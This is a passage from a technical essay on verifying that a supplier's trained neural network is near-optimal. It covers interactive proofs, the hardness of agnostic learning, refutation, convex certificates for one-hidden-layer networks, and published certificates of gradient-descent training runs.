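With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the supplier proves that every setting of the weights gets at least 1,400 of the 10,000 examples wrong. Then L(H) is at least 12.8 percent, and a delivered network with a loss of 15 percent is at most 2.2 points worse than the best. The verifier can reveal S, because knowing S doesn't let the supplier change f*. But it needs a separate, private sample to measure the delivered network's loss.

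The argument doesn't use the VC dimension, so the bound is as sound for a network with a billion weights as for a single threshold. Completeness is harder, because an honest supplier can prove a useful bound only if the lowest error achievable on the sample is nearly as high as L(H). For a single unit that separates points in a plane with a straight line, the VC dimension d is 3, and 10,000 examples are enough to keep the difference between the two errors to a couple of percentage points. A large network can fit its weights to random quirks of the sample. If some setting of the weights reproduces every label in S, the lowest sample error is zero, and the certificate establishes only that L(H) is at least −1.2 percent.

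Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that this happens with ordinary image-recognition networks. They replaced the labels on 50,000 small photographs with random ones, and the networks they trained learned to reproduce those labels without error. No network could predict such labels for new photographs, so L(H) for that distribution equals the loss of random guessing, while the best fit to the sample has zero loss. This ability to memorize also makes it hard to bound a network's loss from its performance on its training data.

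A large enough sample would restore the certificate. The best fit to m examples can fall below L(H) by an amount on the order of √(d/m), so reducing the gap to ε takes about d/ε² examples, as many as learning takes. But a supplier with unlimited computing power can save the verifier most of the labelling.

### Handing the search to the supplier

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives a protocol that verifies near-optimality with α = 1, for arbitrary distributions and every class that polynomial-size circuits can compute. This includes networks that store their weights and do their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, because a moderate number of logic gates can compute them. The class for one architecture is then finite, and the protocol applies to it directly.

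For a million 16-bit weights, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it runs as follows:

1. The verifier draws on the order of 160 billion inputs. It obtains the correct labels for about 3,000 of them, shuffles the whole list and sends it to the supplier without any labels.
2. The supplier returns a label for every input, together with a network h.
3. The verifier compares the supplier's labels with the 3,000 it knows, and rejects if any of them differ.
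4. The supplier proves that, on the list as labelled, the error rate of h is at most ε/4 above the lowest that any network in H achieves.

The supplier can't tell which inputs the verifier has labels for. If more than one label in 800 (a fraction ε/8) is wrong, the check misses all the wrong labels with probability at most δ/2, or 2.5 percent. The verifier needs (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled examples, which doesn't depend on the network.

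The last step is an exhaustive search. A circuit for this search would run every network in H on every input in the list, count each network's errors and compare the lowest count with that of h. The circuit is enormous, but it has few layers for its size and a regular layout. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum devised an interactive proof that lets a verifier check the output of such a circuit without running it. The verifier starts from the claimed output and uses random challenges to replace each claim about one layer with a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check itself. The verifier's running time grows with the circuit's depth and only slowly with its size. There are 2 to the power of 16 million networks, and the time depends on the logarithm of that number, which is 16 million.

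The proof in step 4 certifies, as before, that no network fits the sample much better than h. This is useful here because the sample is so large that, with high probability, each network's loss on it is within ε/4 of its true loss. The few wrong labels that may remain add at most ε/8 to the error in each direction, so h is within ε/2 of the best fit to the sample when measured against the correct labels. Passing from the sample to the distribution adds at most ε/4 for h and ε/4 for the best network, which gives the required total of ε.

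The honest supplier has to evaluate every possible network. With a million 16-bit weights, the number of networks has about 4.8 million digits, so no computer will ever evaluate them all. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* presents the result as a reason to insist on double efficiency, because verification becomes trivial if the honest supplier may use unlimited computing power. The method is realistic only for very small classes, such as functions that depend on just 4 of 100 input bits. That class has about 260 billion candidates, which is a large but feasible number to search.

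The verifier could also do the search itself. In an earlier protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier only provides labels, and the verifier searches for the best function. Their verifier also needs only about 1/ε labelled examples, but it may need exponential time. Both protocols require one party to find the best network for a given set of examples, which can be infeasible for large networks.

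### Few labels, many inputs

Three thousand labelled examples is far below the lower bound of √d/ε², which comes to 40 million for the same network. Both results can hold because they make different assumptions about the labels. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* assumes that a fixed function determines the correct label of every input. Two honest parties then always agree, so the verifier can catch a dishonest supplier by comparing labels. In the proof by Mutreja and Shafer, a new coin toss decides the label each time an input appears. Even an honest supplier's label would differ from the verifier's about half the time, so the comparison would be useless.

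Extra unlabelled inputs don't help in that case either. The verifier may already know that the inputs are drawn uniformly from d points, so it only has to learn about the labels.

The saving therefore depends on labels that different people can reproduce exactly. Suppose the buyer's labellers and an honest supplier disagree on only one image in a thousand. The chance that they agree on all 3,000 test images is about 5 percent, so the verifier would nearly always reject an honest supplier. A rule that tolerated some disagreement would also give a dishonest supplier room to mislabel inputs. When the label is whether a patient's tumour returned, the supplier can't work it out from the scan and would need that patient's records.

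Even with reproducible labels, the verifier needs 160 billion inputs. This may be acceptable where inputs are almost free, as with text or photographs from the internet, provided they come from the distribution on which the buyer will use the network. Reproducible labels do not help where each input is a new patient. A better protocol cannot always avoid this requirement. In the randomly selected classes for which a proper verifier needs on the order of d samples, every example has the label 1, so the verifier knows all the labels in advance and still needs that many inputs.

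### When the data are easier than the worst case

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is on the most favourable set of points. A buyer cares about one distribution, on which the networks may be much less flexible. Bun and colleagues give a lower bound that accounts for this. It applies to testable verification, which assumes a named input distribution for completeness but not for soundness.

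The protocol for rectangles uses a weaker form of identity testing, which compares the described distribution with the real one only on a limited class of functions, called distinguishers. For verification, each network f in H supplies one distinguisher, which equals 1 on an example that f mislabels and 0 on any other, so its average is the loss of f. If no distinguisher's average differs by more than ε/2 between the two distributions, then every network has nearly the same loss under both. The verifier can then compute the best network from the description, and its real loss will be within ε of the lowest in H.

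A good tester of this kind therefore yields a verification protocol. The protocol may be impractical for networks, since the supplier must describe the whole distribution of, say, medical scans, and the verifier must search through all the networks. Bun and colleagues count only the verifier's samples, not the description or the search. Conversely, a testable verification protocol gives a way to test whether the networks in H can distinguish the labels from coin tosses.

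The lower bound depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. To define it, we draw m inputs from the named distribution and label each by a coin toss. We then find the network in H that agrees with the most labels, and subtract the share of labels it gets wrong from the share it gets right. The Rademacher complexity R_m is the average of this difference over many repetitions. It is 1 if the networks can fit any labels on m typical inputs, and close to 0 if they can do little better than guessing.

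Bun and colleagues prove that if R_m is greater than 4ε and m is at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, testable verification takes at least on the order of √m samples. For ε = 0.01, R_m > 4ε means that some network gets more than 52 percent of the random labels right.

The reason is again that the verifier rarely sees an input twice. Suppose a distribution draws evenly from a list of m inputs, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin toss. Some network has a loss below 48 percent on this distribution. But a verifier with far fewer than √m samples will probably see no repeats, so its data will look just like inputs from the named distribution with a new coin toss for every label. Every network has a loss of 50 percent on data labeled that way.

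For an upper bound, about m samples are enough once m is so large that R_m is a small fraction of ε, because every network's loss on the sample is then close to its true loss. Verification therefore needs roughly between √m and m samples, where m is the sample size at which the networks stop fitting random labels. The number of weights affects this range only by changing m.

Suppose a machine produces only 1,000 distinct readings, and a network classifies them. Even with a billion weights, the network can only choose one label for each reading. Its ability to fit random labels disappears after about 1,000/ε² samples, which is 10 million for ε = 0.01. The general formula for learning with a billion 16-bit weights gives 160 trillion samples for the same ε.

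Natural images vary far more than that, and it is not obvious how they compare with the worst case. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that networks can fit random labels on 50,000 photographs. The square root of 50,000 is about 220, fewer than the 10,000 samples the buyer needs anyway to check accuracy to within a percentage point. For the lower bound to exceed 10,000, the networks would have to get 52 percent of the labels right on more than 100 million photographs. They could do this by memorizing 4 million of the labels and guessing the rest, and 16 million bits of storage might well be enough for that.

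A buyer can try the experiment by assigning random labels to a large set of its own inputs and training a network on them. If the network fits the labels noticeably better than chance, the Rademacher complexity is high, and verifying near-optimality will be correspondingly harder. If the network fails to fit them, the buyer learns less, because training may have missed a setting of the weights that fits them well.

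## Why an honest supplier may be unable to deliver a near-optimal network

However many samples the verifier has, completeness requires an honest supplier who runs in polynomial time, and such a supplier probably doesn't exist for neural networks. If both parties see only random examples, a protocol that works for every distribution would solve a learning problem that researchers believe is intractable.

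### Running both parties on one computer

Suppose someone has a doubly efficient protocol for a class H, in which the verifier V and the honest supplier P both see only random examples. Anyone can then learn H without a supplier:

1. Draw enough examples from D for both parties.
2. Run V and P on the same computer, give each its own share of the examples, and pass their messages back and forth.
3. Output the hypothesis that V outputs.

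By completeness, this hypothesis has a loss of at most L(H) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time is the sum of two polynomials. The procedure is therefore an efficient agnostic learner for H, and if H has no such learner, it has no such protocol either.

The argument does not use soundness, so the obstacle would remain even if every supplier were honest. The argument also applies to the looser versions of the definition. A protocol with a factor α gives a learner with the same factor, and a protocol for one input distribution gives a learner for that distribution.

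The converse also holds, because a verifier with an efficient agnostic learner can ignore the supplier and learn alone. Verification from random examples is therefore possible in polynomial time exactly when learning is. The supplier can help only by reducing the number of examples the verifier needs, as with the side-by-side thresholds.

Whether efficient learning is possible can depend on whether the learner must output a member of H. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, recall a standard example, the rules that answer "yes" when every condition on at least one of three lists holds. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, which few researchers expect, no efficient learner can always output a good rule of this form, although one can output a good function of another form.

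The corresponding result for networks is a proof, cited in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), that training ReLU networks is "∃R-complete". This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The result limits a supplier who must find the best weights for a fixed architecture, but the supplier might instead deliver a larger network that does as well as anything in H. Ruling that out requires a hardness result for "improper" learning, where the hypothesis can be any function that a computer can evaluate quickly.

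If a class H is hard to learn improperly, so is any class H′ that contains it. Because L(H′) ≤ L(H), a learner that gets within ε of the best function in H′ also gets within ε of the best in H. An improper hardness result for a single unit therefore applies to every architecture that can represent that unit.

### A single unit is already hard

A halfspace is a function that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cut-off. Two ReLU units can pass a weighted sum z through a layer unchanged, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Any ReLU network with at least two units in each layer and a cut-off at the output can therefore compute every halfspace.

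If some halfspace makes no errors, linear programming finds one efficiently. The problem becomes much harder when even the best halfspace makes a few errors. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) covers the case where inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and the best halfspace errs on at most a small fixed share of them, such as 1 percent. It shows that, under an assumption explained below, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a loss even slightly below 50 percent (formally, 1/2 − 1/n^c for any constant c). This rules out every constant factor α, so allowing a larger α doesn't help.

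This problem arises even when near-optimality is easy to verify. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, a buyer could count errors to confirm that a halfspace with a 1 percent loss is near-optimal, but no efficient supplier could be relied on to find that halfspace.

Daniely's assumption concerns lists of equations, each specifying whether the number of 1s among K of n unknown bits is even or odd. In a long random list, no choice of the bits satisfies much more than half the equations. Daniely assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a list from one in which some choice satisfies nearly all of them. Gaussian elimination can find a choice that satisfies every equation, if one exists. But when a fixed share of the equations may fail, the best known algorithms need on the order of n^(K/2) equations, and Daniely assumes hardness only for much shorter lists.

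Such assumptions can turn out to be false. Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had earlier based similar results on a more general assumption, which other researchers refuted about a year later. Deriving improper hardness from P ≠ NP alone would be safer, but Daniely considers this unlikely without a breakthrough in complexity theory. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) partly does this by deriving lower bounds from NP-hardness that also count the learner's samples.

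Learning is still hard when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the labels are arbitrary. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) prove this for learning halfspaces and for fitting a single ReLU unit to numerical labels. They assume that "learning with errors", the problem of solving linear equations modulo some number when each equation contains a small random error, takes nearly exponential time. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard.

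The best known method for Gaussian inputs fits a polynomial to the labels. Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) prove in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* that, for a family of classes that includes halfspaces, a degree of about 1/ε² is enough for an error tolerance of ε, down from 1/ε⁴ in the earlier general analysis. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the degree is about 100, ignoring constants. With 100 input variables, such a polynomial has about 10^59 coefficients. The running time is polynomial in the number of variables for a fixed ε, but it is not polynomial in 1/ε, and double efficiency requires both.

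Other lower bounds need no unproven assumption but apply only to algorithms that learn through statistical queries. In each query, the learner requests the average of some quantity over D and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. Most known learning algorithms have a version that works this way. Daniely proves that no efficient algorithm of this type does noticeably better than guessing on nearly separable data. For polynomial threshold functions, which generalize halfspaces, the degree found by Pesenti and colleagues nearly matches a statistical-query lower bound.

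For Gaussian inputs, unlike arbitrary ones, a looser benchmark helps. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness for α = 1 to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, but also notes that polynomial-time algorithms can reach a constant multiple of the optimal loss.

### Networks that are hard to learn without any noise

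A small network that makes no errors can still be hard to learn. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) constructs labels from a secret key. Each input is a random table of numbers. To compute its label, one multiplies the table by the key, rounds the results and adds them up, using arithmetic modulo a prime. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute every label exactly if its weights contain the key.

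The labels look random to anyone without the key. Qian proves that no efficient learner, not even one with a quantum computer, can learn these networks from random examples, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The result holds for uniformly distributed inputs and covers improper learners, which may output a predictor of a different form from the network they are learning. An exhaustive search over keys succeeds with a number of examples roughly proportional to the key's length, so the difficulty comes from computation rather than a shortage of data.

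Here the buyer can easily check a network's quality by counting its errors. A supplier who generated the labels has the key and can deliver a perfect network, but even an honest supplier who has only examples cannot find one in polynomial time.

Learning can become feasible when the problem has more structure. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs when the network is a sum of ReLU units with positive weights. If the labels don't come from such a network, the guarantee allows the loss to exceed the optimum by a polynomial factor, which is much weaker than α = 1.

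### Proving that nothing fits

Even if the supplier finds a good network by luck or experience, certifying that no other network is much better is about as hard as learning.

In a task called refutation, an algorithm receives labelled examples and has to distinguish two cases. In the "structure" case, some member of H predicts the labels noticeably better than chance. In the "noise" case, a coin toss decided each label. An agnostic learner can easily tell the cases apart by training on half the examples and testing its hypothesis on the other half.

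Kothari and Livni prove the converse, that an efficient refutation algorithm yields an efficient agnostic learner for the same input distribution. Suppose the algorithm uses m examples and outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3 on structured data and at most 1/3 on noise. Replacing the m labels of structured data with coin tosses, one at a time, turns the data into noise and lowers the probability of that output by at least 1/3 in total, so the replacement at some position lowers it by at least 1/(3m).

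At that position, the algorithm's output depends on whether the label is genuine. To predict the label of a new input, the learner puts the input there, tries it with both labels and favors the one that makes the answer "structure" more likely. With m = 1,000 the drop is only about 1 in 3,000, so each prediction is barely better than a guess. A standard technique called boosting combines many such predictors into an accurate one. The learner needs on the order of m³/ε² examples in total. Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning vs. Refutation*, independently found a similar equivalence for the realizable case.

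Suppose an efficient supplier can convince an efficient verifier that L(H) is close to 1/2 whenever the labels are coin tosses. Running the two together gives a refutation algorithm that outputs "noise" if the verifier accepts the certificate and "structure" if it doesn't. Because the certificate is sound, the verifier rarely accepts it when some member of H fits the labels. By Kothari and Livni's result, this algorithm yields an agnostic learner, even though neither party produced a hypothesis.

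With unlimited time, one can refute by searching for the best fit. The number of examples this takes depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class fits random labels. Kothari and Livni define "refutation complexity" as the number of examples an efficient algorithm needs for the same task, which can be much larger. A buyer may therefore have enough data to establish that no network fits, even though neither the buyer nor any efficient supplier can do the calculation.

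### Giving the supplier better access to the data

The argument that verification implies learning assumes that both parties see only random examples. If the supplier can ask for the label of any input, running the two parties together gives only a learner that makes such queries, and such a learner may well exist. Goldwasser and colleagues use these supplier queries to verify Fourier-sparse functions under uniform inputs.

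This workaround depends on knowing the input distribution. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that when an agnostic learner has to succeed for every distribution, any class that is efficiently learnable with queries is also efficiently learnable without them (recounted in Lange and Qiao, 2025, *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*). A doubly efficient protocol for halfspaces on arbitrary distributions would therefore contradict Daniely's assumption even if the supplier could make queries.

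Lange and Qiao extend the limitation to testable learning. A testable learner may reject the data, but not when the inputs follow a specified distribution. Any hypothesis it outputs must be near-optimal whatever the distribution. They prove that any class with an efficient testable learner that uses queries also has an efficient agnostic learner that uses only random examples under the specified distribution.

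Their proof uses refutation. In the simplest case, half the inputs have the label 1, and the labels are either coin tosses or exactly those of some function g in the class. The refutation algorithm invents a random function f, answers all the learner's queries with it, and passes on only those examples whose label agrees with f. There are then two possibilities:

- If the labels are coin tosses, the filter keeps each example with probability 1/2, whatever the input is. The inputs still follow the named distribution, so the learner has to output a hypothesis, which will be wrong about half the time on new examples.
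- If the labels come from g, then f and g agree on every input that passes the filter. The learner either outputs an accurate hypothesis or rejects, because the filter has distorted the input distribution.

The two outcomes differ, so the algorithm can tell noise from structure.

This limits testable verification, in which soundness holds for every distribution. Running the verifier and a querying supplier together gives a testable learner with queries, so no efficient protocol of this kind exists for Fourier-sparse functions if learning parity with noise is hard. The buyer can benefit from the supplier's queries only by trusting that the inputs are uniform.

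Queries can still help a buyer who needs a model of a particular form. Bun and colleagues use them to obtain testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees that output a member of the class, whereas earlier ones output some other function.

The supplier must also be able to label inputs it makes up, not only those in an existing pool. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) compares these two kinds of access for fitting a single ReLU unit to Gaussian inputs. A learner that picks inputs from an existing pool needs more labels than one that makes up its own, unless the pool is extremely large. This holds even when some ReLU unit fits the data perfectly.

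In *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (2023), the supplier receives examples as quantum superpositions, which let it find the best parity efficiently. The verifier is an ordinary computer that uses random examples, and the number it needs doesn't grow with the length of the inputs. The protocol assumes that inputs are uniform and that every parity is either uncorrelated with the labels or correlated with them above some threshold. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* proves that a verifier limited to statistical queries instead of random examples would need exponentially many queries to check agnostic parity learning, even with help from a supplier who has random examples.

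### Testing the assumptions on the data

Another option for the buyer is testable learning without queries, in which the algorithm uses an assumption about the inputs but also checks on the data the properties it needs from that assumption. No finite sample can confirm that inputs are exactly Gaussian, so a typical testable learner only compares certain averages of the data, such as the average product of a few input variables, with their values under the Gaussian distribution. If these match, it fits a polynomial to the labels.

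Bun and colleagues report that this works for halfspaces in time about n^(1/ε²), where n is the number of input variables, and for decision trees with s nodes in time about n^(log(s/ε)). The buyer then needs no supplier, since the learner itself guarantees near-optimality. But the running time for halfspaces is still far too long for small tolerances, and the algorithm may reject any data that don't resemble the named distribution. Medical scans would probably fail the test because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

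*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) applies a similar idea to networks. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. It either outputs a hypothesis with low error on the deployment distribution or rejects because the two distributions differ too much. This setting resembles that of a buyer who can provide many inputs but few labels. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs change smoothly from 0 to 1.

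The method assumes nothing about the buyer's distribution, but it does make an assumption about the training distribution. For the polynomial-time result, the training inputs must be bounded, and simple polynomials evaluated on them must not take extreme values too often. If the same kind of scan has different labels in the two hospitals, no algorithm can detect this from unlabelled scans, so any guarantee must allow for some extra error that depends on both distributions.

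### A certificate for networks with one hidden layer

For one type of network, a supplier can prove that training reached the best possible result on a given set of examples. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a convex optimization problem, provided the layer is wide enough and training penalizes large weights. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum. The problem also has a "dual", whose solutions give lower bounds on the best achievable value of the training objective.

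Such a network computes f(x) = Σ a_j·ReLU(u_j·x), where the sum runs over its hidden units. For m training examples with numerical labels, training minimizes

½·Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + β·R(f), where R(f) = Σ |a_j|·‖u_j‖.

R(f) measures the size of the weights, and β sets how heavily training penalizes it. (The usual penalty on squared weights comes to the same thing once one rescales each unit in the best way.) As a certificate, the supplier gives one number v_i for each example, such that for every vector u of length 1,

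|Σ v_i·ReLU(u·x_i)| ≤ β.

No network of this type, however wide, can then bring the training objective below Σ v_i·y_i − ½·Σ v_i².

The proof uses the fact that a square is never negative, so ½(y_i − f(x_i))² ≥ v_i·(y_i − f(x_i)) − ½v_i² for each example. When these inequalities are added, the only term on the right that depends on the network is −Σ v_i·f(x_i). By the condition on the v_i, this term is at least −β·R(f), which the penalty in the training objective cancels. Pilanci and Ergen's result implies that the best certificate matches the training optimum exactly for a wide enough network.

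The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every u. One can group the vectors u by which examples switch the unit on, then solve a convex problem for each group. The number of groups grows polynomially with the number of examples but exponentially with the input dimension. For 1,000 examples with 10 input variables, there are about 5 × 10^21 groups. Checking only a random sample of groups may help with training, but it does not prove that the condition holds for every u.

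Even a valid certificate says only a limited amount about the loss on new data. If the verifier draws the m examples itself, they are fresh data for any network f fixed in advance, as in the certificate from the best fit to a sample. As long as f's errors aren't too extreme, dividing the lower bound by m gives, up to sampling error,

average of ½(f(x) − y)² over D ≥ (certified bound)/m − (β/m)·R(f).

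If the certified bound is 0.08 per example and β/m is 0.001, a network with R(f) = 20 has an average squared error of at least 0.06. For a network with R(f) = 80, the bound is zero. The certificate therefore limits only networks with small weights, and it bounds squared error, not the share of inputs that a network mislabels. If networks with fairly small weights can memorize the sample, the certified bound is close to zero. A proof that the supplier's training run reached its optimum provides even less information about the delivered network, which may have memorized its training data.

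### What success in practice can show

People train networks by gradient descent every day, with good results. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern the worst case, and an asymptotic bound does not establish how hard it is to train a network of one particular size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that improper hardness means classes of networks can encode prediction problems as hard as breaking a cipher when nothing is assumed about the data. It does not mean that practical networks are unlearnable.

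The reply would be stronger if someone could say which property of real data makes training succeed. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show that the absence of bad local minima, a popular explanation, is not enough. Networks can represent parities, but gradient descent can't learn them efficiently. Tree tensor networks, a simpler kind of model, can also represent every parity. The paper proves that whenever such a model can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum.

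In their models, the difficulty may instead come from saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but can still be reduced. For a parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues find a saddle of order at least n/2, which means that near it the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power n/2. With 20 bits and a step of 0.1, the improvement is at most on the order of one ten-billionth. A supplier whose training has stalled at such a point could honestly mistake it for the optimum.

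Commercial success also does not show that a network is near-optimal, unless its loss is already within the buyer's tolerance. A network that errs on 20 percent of scans may have beaten its competitors even though no one had found a much better setting of its weights. Later models of the same size often improve on earlier ones.

Under their assumptions, the worst-case hardness results rule out a general guarantee that an efficient supplier will find a near-optimal network whenever one exists. They do not show that the delivered network is poor, since the supplier may have found the best setting of the weights.

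Weakening completeness to cover only the distributions where gradient descent succeeds does not remove the burden on the supplier. Those distributions include coin-toss labels, on which every network has a loss of 50 percent. Whatever gradient descent returns is therefore optimal, and the verifier has to accept it. If the protocol is still sound for all other labels, running both parties together and measuring the loss of any accepted network again distinguishes noise from structure. This gives an efficient refutation algorithm, and hence an efficient agnostic learner.

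The protocol could avoid this only if it were allowed to reject honest suppliers when the labels are pure noise. Real tasks often contain some noise. For the million-dollar model, confirming that 20 percent is about the best achievable means confirming that no network could exploit a pattern in the remaining errors. An efficient supplier may be unable to prove this kind of claim.

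## Comparing a model with a named training method instead of the best network

A buyer who can't establish that a network is near-optimal can ask for the weaker guarantee that it is as good as what a stated training method would have produced on the buyer's own distribution. Mutreja and Shafer propose this target because many popular methods have no proven relation to the best model in a class but usually give good enough results in practice. A buyer who would have been satisfied with such a method can have someone else do the training and require that the result be no worse.

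Let A be the method, with its architecture, starting weights and number of steps, and let h_A be the model it returns. Mutreja and Shafer keep the completeness and soundness conditions of PAC verification but replace the optimal loss L(H) with the average loss of A:

L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε.

The average E is over A's random choices and the data it receives. The definition uses an average because the verifier has too little data to run A and so can't know how well any particular run would have gone. This matters when a method is unreliable. If training reaches a loss of 10 percent in nine runs out of ten and gets stuck at 50 percent in the tenth, the average is 14 percent. A supplier may then deliver a network with a loss of 14 percent, although most runs do better. An honest supplier whose run gets stuck can run the training again.

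The benchmark is what the named training method, A, achieves on the given distribution, which can be better than any general guarantee for A. Mutreja and Shafer's example amounts to placing cameras at street corners so that every street has one on at least one end. A simple greedy method uses at most twice the smallest possible number of cameras. On some maps it finds the smallest number, and the supplier then has to come close to that number.

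With this target, an honest supplier only has to run A, so it no longer matters that finding a near-optimal network is hard. Running the verifier and the supplier on one computer still yields a learning algorithm, but only one about as good as A, which already exists. But A may set a low standard, and a poor network passes if A stops training too early.

### Training as a series of questions about averages

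Verification of this kind is best understood for methods that learn through statistical queries, and gradient descent can be written in that form. Let ℓ(w; x, y) be a smooth measure of the error of a network with weights w on one example (x, y). To reduce the average error over D, gradient descent uses its derivative with respect to each weight w_j, which is the average of ∂ℓ/∂w_j over D. Each step therefore takes W statistical queries for a network with W weights. The method then replaces w with w − η·g, where g is the list of answers and η is the step size, and makes the next W queries at the new weights.

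The queries are adaptive, meaning that later ones depend on earlier answers, so answering them accurately from a sample takes more examples than if they were fixed in advance. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, and each example has 1,000 yes-or-no features that are also coin tosses. An analyst with 1,000 examples measures how often each feature agrees with the label, reverses the features that agree less than half the time, and predicts the label by a majority vote of all 1,000. If the analyst then estimates the vote's accuracy from the same 1,000 examples, the result is about 79 percent, although the vote is right only half the time on new data.

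One remedy is to draw new data for every query. Better methods add noise or use random subsets of the data, so that the answers reveal little about the particular sample. The best methods answer k adaptive queries to within τ using √k/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman showed in 2015 that the dependence on √k is essentially unavoidable.

Someone who checks the answers afterwards has an easier task. By then all the questions are fixed, so a new sample is independent of all of them, including the question about the vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a sample of m examples misjudges one fixed average by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2mτ²). Because this bound falls exponentially with m, on the order of log(k)/τ² examples are enough for all k averages at once. Ngo and Kim found this gap between answering and checking, and Mutreja and Shafer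 found it independently.

### A certificate that any user can check

Ngo and Kim turn the observation into a certificate that a supplier publishes once. For a method A without random choices, it works as follows:

1. The supplier runs A, answers each query from its own data to within τ/3, and publishes the final model h with the list of answers.
2. The user runs A again, feeding it the published answers. This reproduces every query in turn. If A does not return h, the user rejects.
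3. The user draws a new sample, computes all k averages on it to within τ/3, and rejects if any of them differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

If the user accepts, every published answer is within τ of the true average on the user's distribution, so the model h is the output of a valid run of A on that distribution with answers of accuracy τ. The certificate is about k·log(1/τ) bits long, since each answer takes a few digits and the user reconstructs the questions.

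The supplier's data may come from a different distribution than the verifier's. Suppose a company trains on scans from one country and publishes a certificate, and hospitals elsewhere test it on scans of their own patients. A hospital that accepts has the same guarantee as if the company had trained on that hospital's patients, because the two populations have the same value for every average that mattered to the training run. A hospital with different scanners may reject. Ngo and Kim guarantee that an honest certificate is accepted only when the two distributions are the same, but soundness holds for any supplier distribution.

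The company does not have to be online for these checks, and the hospitals do not have to trust one another's verdicts. Ngo and Kim also give a version that protects the privacy of patients in the hospital's sample by adding noise to the largest discrepancy before the hospital compares it with the cut-off. At τ = 0.01 and a common level of privacy, the extra samples needed for this protection are about 1 percent of the total, ignoring constants.

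Mutreja and Shafer give an interactive protocol that needs even fewer samples when the queries share a simple structure. Suppose every query in each batch asks what share of patients belongs to some combination of the same 10,000 groups. Estimating all these shares takes on the order of 10,000/τ² examples. Checking the supplier's figures with an identity tester, as for the side-by-side thresholds, takes only about 100/τ², up to a logarithmic factor. This saving does not apply to a network's derivatives, because they can differ for every input.

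### What the certificate costs for a large network

The table compares a small model with a large network at τ = 0.01, ignoring constants and, for the supplier, logarithmic factors. A gradient computation here means finding all the derivatives for one example at one setting of the weights.

| | 1,000 weights, 1,000 steps | A billion weights, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Queries k | 1 million | 100 trillion |
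| Supplier's samples, √k/τ² | 10 million | 100 billion |
| User's samples, log(k)/τ² | 140,000 | 320,000 |
| Length of the certificate | 1 megabyte | 90 terabytes |
| User's gradient computations | 140 million | 32 billion |

The user needs only slightly more samples for the large network than for the small one, although the large one requires 100 million times as many queries. With the constants from Hoeffding's inequality and a 5 percent chance of error, the user needs about 1.6 million samples for the large network. But the certificate is more than 40,000 times as large as that network, which takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

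Checking the certificate also takes about 320 times as much computing as training the network would. The user has to compute the gradient on the whole sample at each of the 100,000 settings of the weights that training passed through. Ordinary training with batches of 1,000 examples would take 100 million gradient computations for the same number of steps. The certificate therefore helps a user who is short of data, but not one who is short of computing power. For the small model, an ordinary computer can do the check quickly.

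The tolerance is a more serious problem. Ngo and Kim's theorem guarantees a good model only if A reaches its goal with any answers accurate to within τ, including answers chosen by an adversary. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over a billion weights, each derivative is about 0.00003. If the derivatives for single examples range over an interval of length 1, the user's test always passes answers that are off by 0.0033, about 100 times the true value. A dishonest supplier could therefore move the weights in almost any direction, and the user would still accept.

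To prevent this, τ would have to be around 0.00001, and the user would need about 320 billion samples. The user would need fewer if the derivatives for single examples were small, since τ is measured relative to their range. For convex problems, researchers can prove that small errors in the gradient do limited harm, but no comparable guarantee is known for large networks in general.

### Random choices and small batches

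Real training also uses random numbers, for the starting weights and often at every step. A supplier who picks them could search for starting weights from which training goes badly. In an interactive protocol the user can supply the random numbers, but a published certificate needs another source. Ngo and Kim use the standard Fiat–Shamir transformation, which computes the random numbers by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything the supplier has committed to so far. The proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random and that a cheating supplier can evaluate it only a limited number of times.

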